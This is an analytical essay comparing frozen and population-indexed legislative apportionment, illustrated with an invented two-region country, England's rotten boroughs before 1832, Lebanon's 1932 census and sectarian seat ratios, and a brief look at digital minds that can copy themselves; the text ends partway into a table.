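# Fixed or population-indexed representation, and what happens when a population can copy itself

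## Two rules for sharing out seats, and how to measure the gap between them

A legislature that represents states, places or communities needs a rule for how many seats each of them gets. The rule also has to cover what happens when one group's population outgrows another's. The growing group's share of seats can grow too, or it can stay where the founders set it. Some countries use both rules at once. In the United States, a state's seats in the House of Representatives depend on its population, while every state has two seats in the Senate.

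Apportionment divides a legislature's seats among states, places or communities. Drawing electoral districts, or districting, is a separate step, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. Karlan (2018), in *Reapportionment, Nonapportionment, and Recovering Some Lost History of One Person, One Vote*, distinguishes the two steps by who carries them out. Congress apportions seats among the American states, and each state then draws its own districts. Gerrymandering, the shaping of district boundaries to favour a party, happens in the second step, so it doesn't affect how many seats a state receives.

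Under fixed shares, or a freeze, each group keeps its share of the seats even if its population changes. The total number of seats can still rise, as long as every group's seats rise in proportion. For example, India's lower house voted on 1 December 2026 to increase its seats by about half while keeping each state's share the same, as Mohan (2026) reported in *Landmark delimitation Bills pass after pitched debates, reshaping India's electoral map*. Under indexed shares, the government recalculates every group's seats from a new population count at set intervals.

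An indexed rule has more parts than a freeze, and each can fail. It needs a count, and someone has to decide the count base, the set of beings counted, which may include some who cannot vote. It needs a trigger, the event or authority that puts a new apportionment into effect. It also needs a formula to decide which state gets the last seat, because populations rarely divide evenly into whole seats.

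The American version shows all three. The Constitution requires an enumeration every ten years. The president then sends Congress each state's population and the number of seats it would get under a formula set by law. About two weeks later, unless Congress steps in, the Clerk of the House sends every governor a certificate with the state's new number of seats. No one has to vote for the change, and Karlan uses an old phrase to describe the arrangement, a "machine that would go of itself".

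Without a trigger for reapportionment, a population-indexed rule leaves seats frozen in practice, however many censuses the country holds. India's constitution requires reapportionment after every census, and the state carried it out after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971. A constitutional amendment then suspended the adjustment in 1976 (Tillin, Vaishnav and Robaina, *Delimitation After Defeat*, 2026).

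### Two measures

Malapportionment is a mismatch between groups' shares of the seats and their shares of the population. The simplest way to see it is to compare the groups' vote weights, meaning the number of seats per person in each group. If one group has twice the vote weight of another, its members have, on average, twice as much representation.

Under a freeze the ratio of two groups' vote weights depends on remarkably little. Say that a slow-growing group has s seats and p people, and a fast-growing group has S seats and P people. The ratio of their vote weights is

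(s ÷ p) ÷ (S ÷ P).

Now let the first population grow by a factor g and the second by a larger factor G, while the seats stay put. The ratio becomes

(s ÷ gp) ÷ (S ÷ GP) = (G ÷ g) × (s ÷ p) ÷ (S ÷ P).

If the groups began with equal vote weights, everything after G ÷ g equals one, which leaves only the ratio of the growth factors. The groups' original sizes don't matter, and neither does growth that both share. If both populations grow tenfold, the ratio of their vote weights stays the same. Enlarging the chamber doesn't change it either, as long as each group keeps its share of the seats, because the extra seats raise both vote weights by the same proportion.

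The second measure covers the whole chamber. Samuels and Snyder (2001) used it in *The Value of a Vote* to calculate malapportionment in 78 countries, and the index named after them is now the standard one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the seats and its share of the population. As Tillin and colleagues explain, the sum is halved because one group's surplus is always some other group's shortfall, so a plain sum would count every misplaced seat twice. The result is the share of seats that would belong to a different group if seats were allocated by population.

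An invented country with two regions and 100 seats can illustrate both measures. At its founding, the Uplands have 4 million people and 40 seats, and the Coast has 6 million people and 60 seats. The founders fixed each region's share of the seats. Over each generation, the Uplands' population grows by half and the Coast's triples.

| | Founding | One generation on | Two generations on |
|---|---|---|---|
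| Uplands population | 4 million | 6 million | 9 million |
| Coast population | 6 million | 18 million | 54 million |
| Uplands share of population | 40% | 25% | 14.3% |
| Uplands seats per million people | 10 | 6.67 | 4.44 |
| Coast seats per million people | 10 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Ratio of vote weights | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Samuels–Snyder index | 0 | 15% | 25.7% |

After one generation the growth factors are 1.5 and 3, so the ratio of vote weights is 2. The Uplands hold 40 percent of the seats with 25 percent of the people, a surplus of 15 percentage points, and the Coast has a deficit of the same size. Half the sum of these gaps is 15, so 15 of the 100 seats are out of place. An indexed rule would move those 15 seats to the Coast and bring the ratio back to 1.

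The ratio doubles with every generation and has no ceiling. The index rises more and more slowly, and in this country it can never reach 40 percent, because the Uplands have only 40 seats that could be misallocated. Somebody who watched only the index would think the problem was levelling off, even though each Coast voter's vote kept losing weight.

The same weakness in the index is clearer with very small groups. If a village with one ten-thousandth of the population gets one percent of the seats, its residents have about a hundred times the vote weight of everybody else, yet the index stays just under one percent. Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Distorted Democracies*, point out more generally that subtracting one share from another misses relative change, so for single districts they divide seats per person by the national average. By that measure, the Uplands stand at 1.6 after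 one generation and the Coast at 0.8.

The index is still useful for whole legislatures, and it gives a sense of what is normal. In Beramendi and colleagues' data on 65 countries, the average lower house has about 6 percent of its seats out of place. The average for upper houses, based on 13 countries, is 26 percent. After one generation, the figure for the Uplands and the Coast is well above the lower-house average and well below the upper-house average.

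Neither number measures who wins. Beramendi and colleagues compared voters' economic views with those of their legislators, and in more than half of the lower-house cases malapportionment accounted for only about a tenth of the gap. In almost half of the legislatures, the overrepresented districts leaned left, so malapportionment did not reliably help the right, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. How much extra seats change policy depends on who lives in the overrepresented districts.

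### What each rule protects

The main reason for indexing is that it keeps persons equal. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a state must apportion both houses of its legislature by population. Alabama, the state in that case, was still using a map based on the 1900 census. As quoted in the Cato Institute's commentary *Evenwel v. Abbott*, the Court reasoned that a state impairs a citizen's right to vote when it substantially dilutes the weight of that vote compared with the votes of people living elsewhere. A voter on the Coast has done nothing to deserve half a vote, because her vote lost weight only when her neighbours had children.

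One objection to putting it this way comes from the law essay *Weightless Votes*, which denies that an individual has any coherent interest in the "weight" of a vote and argues that the American doctrine really protects the political power of numerical groups. That seems at least half right. A single voter almost never decides an election, with or without a full-weight vote, and after a generation the Coast is short 15 legislators, whom its people could only have used together. But these are groups of persons, and their claim to more seats still rests on there being more of them. The objection therefore implies that the group has the complaint rather than the individual, but it does not defeat the case for counting people.

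A freeze gives the parties to a bargain security. Suppose the invented country's constitution requires a two-thirds majority for amendments. At the founding, the Coast has 60 seats and needs at least seven Uplanders to pass one. If seats are indexed to population, a generation later the Coast has 75 and needs none. The Uplands have lost their veto, though nobody has broken a promise. If they had foreseen this, they might well have refused to join, and birth rates would have prevented a union that both regions wanted.

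Founders therefore try to protect a share from later change. Karlan points out that equal representation in the Senate is the one remaining part of the US Constitution that no amendment can take from a state without that state's consent, and asks which state would ever give it. Some unequal arrangements were also deliberate choices. In 1961, the year before the Supreme Court opened the federal courts to complaints about apportionment, 28 American states based their lower houses on population and their upper houses on geography. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Woon (1999), who call unequal representation "the people's choice", found in *Why Did a Majority of Californians Vote to Limit Their Own Power?* that half of those states had written the representation of counties and towns into their original constitutions, and that the others had amended theirs to provide for it.

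The two rules rest on different views of who holds the claim to power. If individual people hold it, a larger group has a larger claim, and a freeze takes something from people born after it was agreed. If the founding parties hold it, a party's claim does not grow with its membership, and a recount looks like a way of changing the agreement by having children. This disagreement has been easier to live with because human populations change slowly. When one group grows by 1 percent a year and another by 2 percent, their vote weights under fixed seats take about 70 years to go from equal to a ratio of two. Even India's long freeze has left a ratio of less than two between two of its largest states, with 1.6 million people per member of parliament in Tamil Nadu and 2.5 million in Uttar Pradesh, on Mohan's figures.

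### Populations that can be copied

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and that may have moral claims if it is conscious or has interests of its own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts its account of such minds from how easily and quickly anyone can copy software exactly. A program and its memory are stored as a long string of digits. Running the same string on a second machine creates a copy, a new running instance of the mind that is identical to the original at the start but may diverge later. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces an infant, while a copy has all the original's skills as soon as it starts running. In human groups, the growth factors g and G result from millions of private decisions over decades. For digital minds, they could depend on how much hardware someone decides to buy. Whether a group's power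 should follow its numbers is an old question, but here the group or its owner can set those numbers at will.

Copying also makes it harder to count persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) observe in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" assumes persons are separate and easy to count, and they see no clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can split into duplicates and merge them again. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, reports the philosopher David Chalmers's related concern that a single widely used model may be many moral patients (beings whose interests count for their own sake) rather than one. Deaths would be harder to count too, because someone could easily bring a digital person back from a saved copy,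 as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes.

Whether any AI system has moral claims is unsettled. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, states that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", referring to its own model. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think current neural networks are unlikely to host consciousness. They add that any consciousness these networks did host would be the wrong kind to ground personhood, partly because frontier systems work as swarms.

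Better tests may not end the argument. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, hold that no experiment can show, without further interpretation, that what it measured was consciousness. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) examines the view that moral standing depends on having experiences that feel good or bad. On that view, anyone who doubts whether a system has such experiences must also doubt whether it has moral standing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject this view, arguing that a system without any feelings could be a person if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life, though they don't believe that today's systems have either.

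*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 percent chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 50 percent chance that someone will have created one by 2050. The sample was small and self-interested, and Caviola and Saad warn that it probably included too many people who already took the idea seriously, but even half these estimates would be well above zero. If some digital minds do have a claim to be represented, the question for apportionment is how many seats should go to a group that can decide its own size.

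## Seats fixed to places: Britain's rotten boroughs

The distribution of England's seats in the House of Commons hardly changed in the century and a half before 1832, although nobody had agreed to freeze it. Of the 658 members who sat in 1830, 402 represented English boroughs, places with the right to elect their own members. *Mapping the State*, a history of the electoral map that Parliament redrew in 1832, traces these rights largely to charters that monarchs had granted to individual towns since the Middle Ages. Most boroughs sent two members, whatever their size. Dunwich, a port on the Suffolk coast, received its two seats in 1298. Stockbridge in Hampshire first sent members in 1563, according to *The Stockbridge Elections*.

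A charter gave seats to a named place and set no date for reviewing them. Britain had no census before 1801, so nobody could compare the boroughs' populations accurately, and no law required anyone to try. The crown could add towns by issuing new charters, but the last English borough to gain seats that way was Newark, in the 1670s. After that, changing which boroughs had seats in practice took an act of Parliament, which needed the votes of members for the existing boroughs.

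Meanwhile, people moved away from some of the boroughs. Old Sarum in Wiltshire had been a cathedral city until the cathedral moved to what is now Salisbury and the townspeople followed. ECPPEC's *Rotten Boroughs*, from a Newcastle University project on eighteenth-century elections, counts three voters there in 1728, seven from 1754 to 1790, and never more than eleven. They met under an elm tree to elect two members. In 1830 The Times reported that wheat and barley were growing on the old rampart and no houses remained. At Dunwich, the sea had eroded so much land by the end of the eighteenth century that only one of the eight medieval parishes was still above water. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, put Dunwich's population in 1831 at 232, with about 33 voters.

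Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no members of Parliament of its own. In an 1831 speech described in History Today, the politician and historian Thomas Macaulay contrasted Manchester and its 200,000 people with Old Sarum, which had two members despite having no inhabitants. Manchester residents who owned enough freehold land could vote for Lancashire's two county members.

| | People, about 1831 | Borough voters | Members before the Reform Act | Members after it |
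|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Sarum | none | 11 or fewer | 2 | 0 |
| Dunwich | 232 | about 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Manchester | about 200,000 | none | 0 | 2 |

The radical writer Thomas Paine complained in a footnote to *The Rights of Man* that nearly all the represented parts of England were losing people while the unrepresented parts gained them. But drift can happen even when the represented places are growing, if other places grow faster. Encyclopaedia Britannica's 1842 entry *Dunwich* gives the borough 184 inhabitants in 1801 and 232 in 1831, so what was left of Dunwich grew by about a quarter in thirty years. Manchester grew much faster. The English case was in one respect harsher than that of the Uplands and the Coast, where each region began with seats. An English town that began without seats could not gain any by growing.

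### How an empty borough became property

A rotten borough had very few voters but still elected members. In a pocket borough, a patron controlled who won. The patron was usually a landowning family, but sometimes an employer or a government body such as the Admiralty. A borough could be one without being the other. Malton in Yorkshire had 300 voters, a respectable number, but it was a pocket borough because most of its property belonged to the Marquis of Rockingham and his heirs, as the history site The Peel Web notes. Stockbridge's voters, by contrast, openly sold their votes and kept the money themselves. Old Sarum was both a rotten borough and a pocket borough.

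Patrons tended to gain control of rotten boroughs because a handful of votes is easy to control. In 29 boroughs the right to vote came with particular plots of property, called burgages, so anyone who bought the plots also bought the votes. The Pitt family owned every burgage in Old Sarum from 1754 to 1790. From 1802 the owner was the Earl of Caledon, who lived in Ireland and, according to ECPPEC, used the borough to support his family's trade with India. Two of his cousins held its seats from 1820 until the borough was abolished. In Mitchell, a Cornish hamlet with seven voters by 1831, the two patrons usually sold the seats to supporters of the government, and no election was contested after 1784.

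As a borough lost residents, it became cheaper to control, but its seats kept their full value because two members elected by seven voters had the same powers in the Commons as two members for Yorkshire. An owner also had a reason to keep the borough small, since new residents could bring new voters. One pamphleteer accused the Luttrells, who dominated the declining port of Minehead, of engineering the town's decline to protect their hold on it. A hostile pamphlet is poor evidence that they did so, but they did stand to gain from the decline.

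Ownership of this kind was common. Aidt and Franck class 188 of England's 244 constituencies as under a patron's control, although their generous definition includes partial control and any seat without a contested election since 1802. They also cite a 1793 petition from a reform society, which counted 157 members whom 84 individuals sent to Parliament and another 150 who owed their seats to the recommendation of 70 more. The petitioners were arguing for reform, but if their figures were roughly right, 154 people chose a majority of the Commons, 307 of the 558 members it had before Irish members joined.

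Parliament occasionally punished a single borough, usually for bribery. Stockbridge nearly lost its members in 1694. In 1821 Parliament abolished the Cornish borough of Grampound for corruption and gave its two seats to Yorkshire. Bribery could therefore trigger the loss of a borough's seats, but this missed the worst cases, because a patron who already controlled all seven votes didn't need to bribe anyone.

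### Locke and Paine against the list

John Locke described the growing mismatch between seats and population in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He observes in section 157 that people and wealth move, while private interest preserves old privileges after the reasons for them have gone. His example is "the bare name of a town", with hardly a sheepcote's worth of housing left, that sends as many representatives as a populous and wealthy county. Locke says everyone agrees that this needs a remedy, but he finds it hard to say who may provide one, because the people set up the legislature by an original act that no lesser power can alter, and the people themselves cannot act while the government stands.

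In section 158, Locke gives the job of reallocating seats to the executive. The king already decides when Parliament meets, so Locke allows him to set the number of members for each place as well, by reason rather than by custom. Seats would be in proportion to what each place contributes to the public, so a rich town could deserve more than its population alone would justify. Locke insists that the king would only be restoring the original legislature, but he would also be choosing the assembly that was supposed to restrain him. Charles II and James II had spent much of the 1680s rewriting borough charters in the hope of friendlier parliaments, and an executive with Locke's power could do the same on the pretext of a census.

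Paine looked for the remedy outside the government. The main text of *The Rights of Man* (1791), reprinted in *The Writings of Thomas Paine, Volume II*, compares England with revolutionary France, whose new constitution gave each place representatives in proportion to its taxpaying inhabitants or electors. This rule indexed seats to a count, though the count covered far fewer people than the whole population. England had no such rule. By Paine's figures, Yorkshire had nearly a million people and Rutland had less than a hundredth as many, but each sent two county members. Old Sarum, with fewer than three houses, also sent two members, while Manchester, with over sixty thousand people, sent none.

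Paine's history was weaker than his arithmetic. He explained the charters as bribes that William the Conqueror and his descendants had used to hold down a defeated country, which doesn't easily explain a charter for a prosperous port in 1298 or members for Stockbridge in 1563. His constitutional argument doesn't depend on this history. He saw a paradox in asking a legislature formed under a bad rule to change that rule, and wrote of "vitiated bodies reforming themselves". He wanted the nation to elect a general convention to change it.

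### What the defenders said

The statesman Edmund Burke, Paine's opponent in that book, was among those who held that people could be represented without electing anyone. This theory is usually called virtual representation. It holds that a member serves the whole nation rather than the place that elected him, and that a town with no members is adequately represented if enough members share its interests. Supporters of the existing system developed it to answer American colonists who refused to pay a 1765 tax without members of their own. In a public letter of 1792 about Irish Catholics, Burke defined virtual representation as shared interests, feelings and desires between people and those who act in their name. He added that it could not last long without "a substratum in the actual", meaning that real voters had to elect somebody at some point.

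The theory fitted eighteenth-century England better than its reputation suggests. *Mapping the State* reports the historian Paul Langford's finding that most English people lived within a few miles of land belonging to a member of Parliament. County members, and members with business or property in the unrepresented towns, attended to those towns' affairs. The share of members with commercial connections rose from one in nine before 1761 to one in four by 1832. Defenders could also point out that Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had sent few petitions for seats.

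But a merchant sitting for Canterbury could speak for Manchester only until Manchester's interests conflicted with those of landowners. They did after 1815, because the corn laws kept out cheap foreign grain, which protected farmers but made bread dearer in the manufacturing towns. The towns did not stay silent either. Aidt and Franck count more than 3,000 petitions about reform between November 1830 and June 1832. The theory also did not cover people whose interests matched no member's property. During the 1820s, at least eighty members in each parliament had recognisable links to the Caribbean slave economy. This gave planters ample virtual representation, but the people they enslaved had to rely on the consciences of members who did not share their interests.

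Burke had also argued, in 1770, that the Commons needed professional men, and others used this argument to defend the pocket borough. Robert Jenkinson, a future prime minister, gave the fullest version in 1792. He argued that country gentlemen were too busy with their estates to run a government, and that merchants usually entered Parliament too late in life to learn how. Lawyers, officers and other "men of business" could do it, in his view, but they lacked the money or local standing to win a large constituency, so they needed a patron with a seat to give. The two William Pitts, Charles James Fox and Burke all entered Parliament through such patrons.

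The list is impressive, but it includes only successes. Rotten boroughs also gave seats to the Earl of Caledon's cousins and, on average, to twenty men per parliament who had made fortunes in India. A patron could choose a brilliant young man, but nothing obliged him to. At most, Jenkinson's argument shows that a legislature might want some seats that don't depend on popular elections. It gives no reason for attaching those seats to Old Sarum or for leaving Manchester without a seat.

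Robert Inglis, the member for Oxford University, gave the fullest defence of the existing system in March 1831. He praised its "absence of symmetry" for giving every interest in the country a voice. He also warned that reform would give too much weight to trade and manufactures and ruin agriculture, which he called the nation's "only permanent interest". Redistributing seats would indeed have moved power from agriculture to trade and manufactures, because the population had already shifted in that direction.

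### The members vote on their own seats

Proposals for reform had failed for decades. In 1783 the younger Pitt proposed adding up to a hundred county members, and ten years later Charles Grey brought a motion for reform. A bill in 1810 won 92 votes, and another in 1822 won 148. Reformers got their chance in November 1830, when the Tory prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, announced that the system had the country's full confidence. He had to resign within days. Grey, by then an earl and leader of the Whigs, replaced him and promised "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow".

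His government's first bill named the boroughs that would lose their seats, and the members for those boroughs voted on it with everyone else on 22 March 1831. The Commons passed the second reading by 302 votes to 301. The Spectator's *Summary Analysis of the Division*, printed four days later, sorted the English members by the kind of seat they held. In a "close" borough, a patron or a small governing body controlled the result.

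| English members sitting for | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Counties | 53 | 27 |
| Open boroughs | 93 | 42 |
| Close boroughs | 83 | 168 |
| Boroughs due to lose every member | 29 | 79 |
| Boroughs due to lose one member | 31 | 59 |

The last two rows cover boroughs already counted in the table as open or close. According to the division list in the UK Parliament archive, both members for Old Sarum voted against the bill. The same list shows that members from England and Wales opposed it by 241 to 238 and Scottish members by 26 to 13, but Irish members supported it by 53 to 36, which gave the bill its majority. Most of Ireland's small boroughs had lost their seats thirty years earlier, at the union with Britain.

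Aidt and Franck find that, once party is taken into account, members for doomed boroughs were no more likely than others to vote no, and neither were members for boroughs with a patron. This is evidence against the idea that members with no objection to reform voted no merely to save their own seats. Twenty-nine members even voted to abolish the boroughs they sat for. But patrons also exerted influence through party. A patron had little need to give a member orders if he had already picked one who agreed with him, and Aidt and Franck find that boroughs with patrons elected fewer Whigs in 1830. Holding party constant therefore hides much of the patrons' influence. It is also possible that Tory members opposed reform on principle and would have done so from any seat. Votes alone cannot show whether they were acting on principle or defending a patron's property.

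Patrons sometimes pressured members directly. Fox had told the Commons in 1797 that a member who sat for a lord was expected to "implicitly obey the orders of a single constituent". In 1831 Henry Bulwer, a Whig who owed his seat at Wilton to a Tory patron, was absent from the vote. The majority was one, so similar pressure on a few more members would have been enough to reverse the result.

### How the Reform Act passed

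Grey knew he could not get the bill through its later stages with a majority of one, and he persuaded the king to dissolve Parliament. The election that followed became close to a referendum on reform. Whigs and Radicals went from 220 to 289 of the 513 English and Welsh seats, many of them in boroughs the new bill would abolish. In September the Commons passed a second bill by more than a hundred votes.

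The House of Lords, where many of the patrons sat, rejected the bill on 8 October by 199 votes to 158. The Peel Web's *Peel's criticism of parliamentary reform* records widespread riots at the news, with deaths, particularly in Bristol, Derby and Nottingham. The government introduced a third bill, with some concessions, in December. In April 1832 the Lords voted for it by a majority of nine, which was too small to protect it from hostile amendments. Grey then demanded that William IV promise to create as many new lords as the bill needed, and offered to resign if the king refused. The king did refuse at first, but gave way when Wellington could not form a government to replace Grey's. The Tory lords let the bill through rather than lose their permanent majority, and it became law on 7 June.

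For the one-vote division of March 1831, Aidt and Franck find more evidence of peaceful pressure than of the fear of revolution that historians have long credited. For every extra 10,000 people at reform meetings and demonstrations in his county, a member was 2.5 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Urban violence had an effect when they tested it alone, but it lost statistical significance once they included petitions and reform meetings. Rural riots had no measurable effect, though they may have mattered more at other stages. In an earlier study of the 1831 election, Aidt and Franck found that pro-reform candidates did better near places where farm labourers had rioted.

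Self-interest also helped the bill, which offered gains as well as losses. County members, whose landowning supporters stood to gain both seats and voters, were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other members. A legislature full of borough owners eventually reformed itself, which Paine had thought paradoxical. Reform came half a century after Pitt's proposal, and it required mass agitation outside Parliament and an inducement to the counties. The royal prerogative to create lords overcame the last obstacle, so Locke was partly right about where a remedy would have to come from.

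### One reallocation and a new list

The Act took both members from 55 boroughs and the only member from Higham Ferrers. Thirty more boroughs lost one of their two members, and the combined borough of Weymouth and Melcombe Regis went from four to two. This freed 143 seats, according to Salmon (2002), *The re-distribution of English and Welsh seats in 1832*. New boroughs received 65 of them, including two each for Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and nineteen others. The counties, including the Isle of Wight, received another 65. Eight went to Scotland and five to Ireland.

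Early versions of the bill used population thresholds to decide which boroughs would lose seats, allowing two members for a borough of 4,000 people. In UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Reform Bill England*, a debate from July 1831, one member objected that the government was using a census several years old, and that with current figures six boroughs on the list for abolition would keep one of their members. For the final version, Thomas Drummond, the army engineer in charge of the boundary survey, ranked the small boroughs by a formula. He divided each borough's number of houses by the average for the group, did the same with its tax payments, and added the two results. This gave equal weight to people and wealth, the two things Locke had seen move from place to place. The 56 boroughs at the bottom lost all their seats.

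Even when it passed, the Act left votes far from equal in weight. A borough that just cleared the early threshold of 4,000 people would have had as many members as Manchester, which had about fifty times the population. Some pocket boroughs also survived, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick.

Parliament used Drummond's formula to decide one list of boroughs and made no arrangement to use it again. The extracts in Gash (1973), *The Reform Act of 1832*, show that the drafters knew how to write a recurring duty, because they required parish officers to draw up a new list of voters "in every succeeding Year" and barristers to check it. But the Act required no such review of the seats. It attached them to named places, as the charters had, and the people redrawing the borough boundaries described their work as "intended to last for a century". Towns kept growing at different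 rates, and Parliament had to pass new acts to move seats again in 1867 and 1885. Britain had no permanent body to review the seats until 1944.

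## Shares fixed between communities: Lebanon and the census of 1932

Lebanese law gives seats in parliament to religious communities, an arrangement called confessional representation. Each of the 128 seats belongs to a district and to a community, so one district may have two seats for Maronites and one for Sunni Muslims. (The Maronites, the country's largest Christian community, belong to an Eastern church that recognises the pope.) Only a Maronite can stand for a Maronite seat, but the district's voters, whatever their religion, choose among the candidates. Half of the seats are for Christians and half for Muslims, a category that in Lebanese politics includes the Druze, whose faith grew out of Shia Islam. By custom, the president is a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia.

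These shares are fixed but, unlike Old Sarum's seats, they were originally based on a population count. Lebanon's founders used the 1932 census, held under French rule, and the country has not held another since.

### Who counted as Lebanese

France took control of what is now Lebanon after the First World War. The core of the territory was Mount Lebanon, a former Ottoman province where at least two-thirds of the people were Christian. In 1920 the French added the coastal cities, the Bekaa valley and the south, where most people outside Beirut were Muslim. The enlarged country was about half Christian and half Muslim, so the result of any census depended on whom the officials chose to count.

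The emigrants mattered most, according to *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin, 2009). About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's population had left in the decades before the First World War, mainly for the Americas and mainly because the silk industry was declining. Most of them were Christians. When the French held a first census in 1921, they compromised by including only the emigrants who paid taxes. Including them raised the Christian share from 50.8 to 53.4 percent. Muslim leaders, who rejected the new borders, called for a boycott of the census.

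Ten years later, Muslim politicians themselves asked for a census because they hoped it would give them a larger share of power. The count in early 1932 was chaotic. Some Muslim leaders urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis, while others demanded to be registered as Syrians. Afterwards the Maronite patriarch complained that officials had recorded Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese, and Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees, who were Christians.

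The census produced several totals. France had created Lebanese nationality on 30 August 1924, and people living in the country on that date generally received it. Those who had already left had to apply. Officials therefore sorted emigrants by whether they had left before or after that date, and by whether they paid taxes. The parliament elected in 1943 had 55 seats, and the last column below shows how many of them Christians would have received under each total.

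| Who is included | Christians | Muslims and Druze | Christian seats out of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 396,946 | 386,469 | 27.9 |
| The government's version: roughly, residents and emigrants who left after August 1924 | 466,637 | 398,208 | 29.7 |
| Residents and all registered emigrants | 612,790 | 423,934 | 32.5 |

Among residents, the Christian lead was only 10,477 people. The census recorded 31,992 resident Armenians, so without them Muslims would have been ahead by more than 21,000.

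The political scientist Rania Maktabi drew a stronger conclusion in *The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited* (1999). In a passage quoted in The Nation's *The World's Most Dangerous Census*, she argues that the country had a Muslim majority from its creation, and that "there was no demographic rationale for Christian political dominance". The official count of residents shows such a majority only if one leaves out people whom the state had accepted as citizens, such as the Armenians, or adds residents whom it had not. Lebanon certainly had residents without citizenship. Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German political foundation, links statelessness in Lebanon today to the nationality decisions of the 1920s. Chatty, Mansour and Yassin estimated in 2013 that up to 100,000 Bedouins in Lebanon, about two-thirds of the Bedouin population, had no Lebanese nationality.

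Jaulin disputes Maktabi's legal claim that the census rules let emigrants bypass the nationality law, but agrees that politics shaped the figures. Pressure came from both Christians and Muslims, and the government in effect adjusted the count until both could accept it. After the census, President Charles Debbas ruled that emigrants who had left before August 1924 could become citizens only if they returned for good, because he wanted Muslim leaders to take part in the country's politics. This removed most of those emigrants from the ratios. Christian leaders protested, but the official Christian share fell to 53.3 percent, from the 58.5 percent it would have been with all registered emigrants included.

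After the 1932 census results came out, Émile Eddé, a Maronite leader, proposed reducing Lebanon's Muslim population by giving the Muslim city of Tripoli to Syria. He later suggested moving some Muslims elsewhere. Neither plan succeeded.

### Six to five

The lasting ratio of six Christian seats to five Muslim ones came out of a dispute in 1943, shortly before Lebanon became independent. The acting head of state, Ayoub Tabet, brought emigrants who had applied for nationality from abroad back into the electorate, and gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22, compared with 22 and 20 in the previous chamber. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election, while the patriarch and most Christian leaders refused to give way. The French general in charge and the Egyptian prime minister then negotiated a division of 29 to 24. Finally, the British representative, Edward Spears, suggested the six-to-five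 ratio, or 30 seats to 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

The six-to-five ratio gives Christians 54.5 percent of the seats, close to their share in the government's version of the 1932 count. Later writers often treated the ratio as a census finding. *Religious Groups In Lebanon*, a scholarly article on the country's demography, describes the residents of 1932 as having a Christian majority of six to five, although Christians and Muslims among them were almost equal in number. The Monthly's *Restoration of Nationality Law* (2025) puts Christians at 65 percent in the 1932 census, more than any of the official totals.

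During the same summer, Béchara al-Khoury, a Maronite, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni, reached a verbal agreement known as the National Pact. Christians would give up French protection and Muslims the aim of joining Syria. Khoury became president and Solh prime minister. The pact set the pattern of a Maronite president and a Sunni prime minister, and a ratio of six Christians to five Muslims became the rule for parliament and the civil service.

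Spears had made the ratio conditional on a new census, but nobody had a duty to hold one. In 1946 a Sunni movement, the Najjadeh, called for the census. President Khoury kept putting it off and, remembering the uproar over Tabet's seats, considered reopening the ratio out of the question. His delays began the freeze without a vote on whether to have one.

### How much the ratio explains the war

Civil war broke out in April 1975 and lasted until 1990. One possible explanation is the frozen ratio. By the 1970s Muslims probably outnumbered Christians but still had five seats for every six held by Christians. In 1986 the Israeli demographer Arnon Soffer argued that the division of power no longer matched the population. Jaulin cites his article as typical of demographic explanations for Lebanon's crises.

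Such explanations do not fit the timing well. The communities' numbers changed gradually over thirty years, without visible political decay. *Lebanon's First Postwar Parliamentary Election, 1992* (el Khazen, 1998) describes the 1972 election as the freest and most orderly since independence. The presence of armed Palestinian groups, however, changed quickly. An agreement of 1969 allowed them to fight Israel from Lebanese territory, and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) moved its base to Lebanon after Jordan expelled it in 1970–71. Lebanese parties disagreed bitterly about whether the state should restrain these groups. The war is usually dated from an attack by Christian gunmen on a bus carrying Palestinians.

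Class mattered as well. Many Shia had moved from the poor south to the slums around Beirut, where left-wing parties recruited. A few more Muslim deputies would have done little to improve the migrants' wages or housing. Syria and Israel later sent in their armies.

A reform proposed early in the war provides a rough test of the demographic explanation. In February 1976, less than a year after the fighting began, President Suleiman Franjieh announced a reform that gave Muslims more balanced representation in parliament and the prime minister more power. The war continued for another fourteen years. If the ratio had been its main cause, a proposal to change it should have had more effect, although the offer may have come too late, since by then the militias were fighting for territory and survival. The fighting also did not always divide Christians from Muslims. Near the end, army units under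 the Maronite general Michel Aoun fought the Lebanese Forces, a Christian militia, for control of East Beirut.

The ratio probably did its damage by weakening the state before the war. Any government would have found it difficult to decide what to do about the Palestinian groups. It was harder for Lebanon's because many Muslims thought it underrepresented them, and they had no regular procedure for correcting that.

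### Taif: a second fixed ratio

In October 1989 the surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in the Saudi city of Taif and signed the agreement that led to the end of the war. It moved powers from the president to the prime minister and cabinet, and divided parliament equally between Christians and Muslims. El Khazen describes the agreement as a bargain among outside powers as much as among the Lebanese, and ties its terms to the military balance at the time.

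| | Before the war | Agreed at Taif | Since 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
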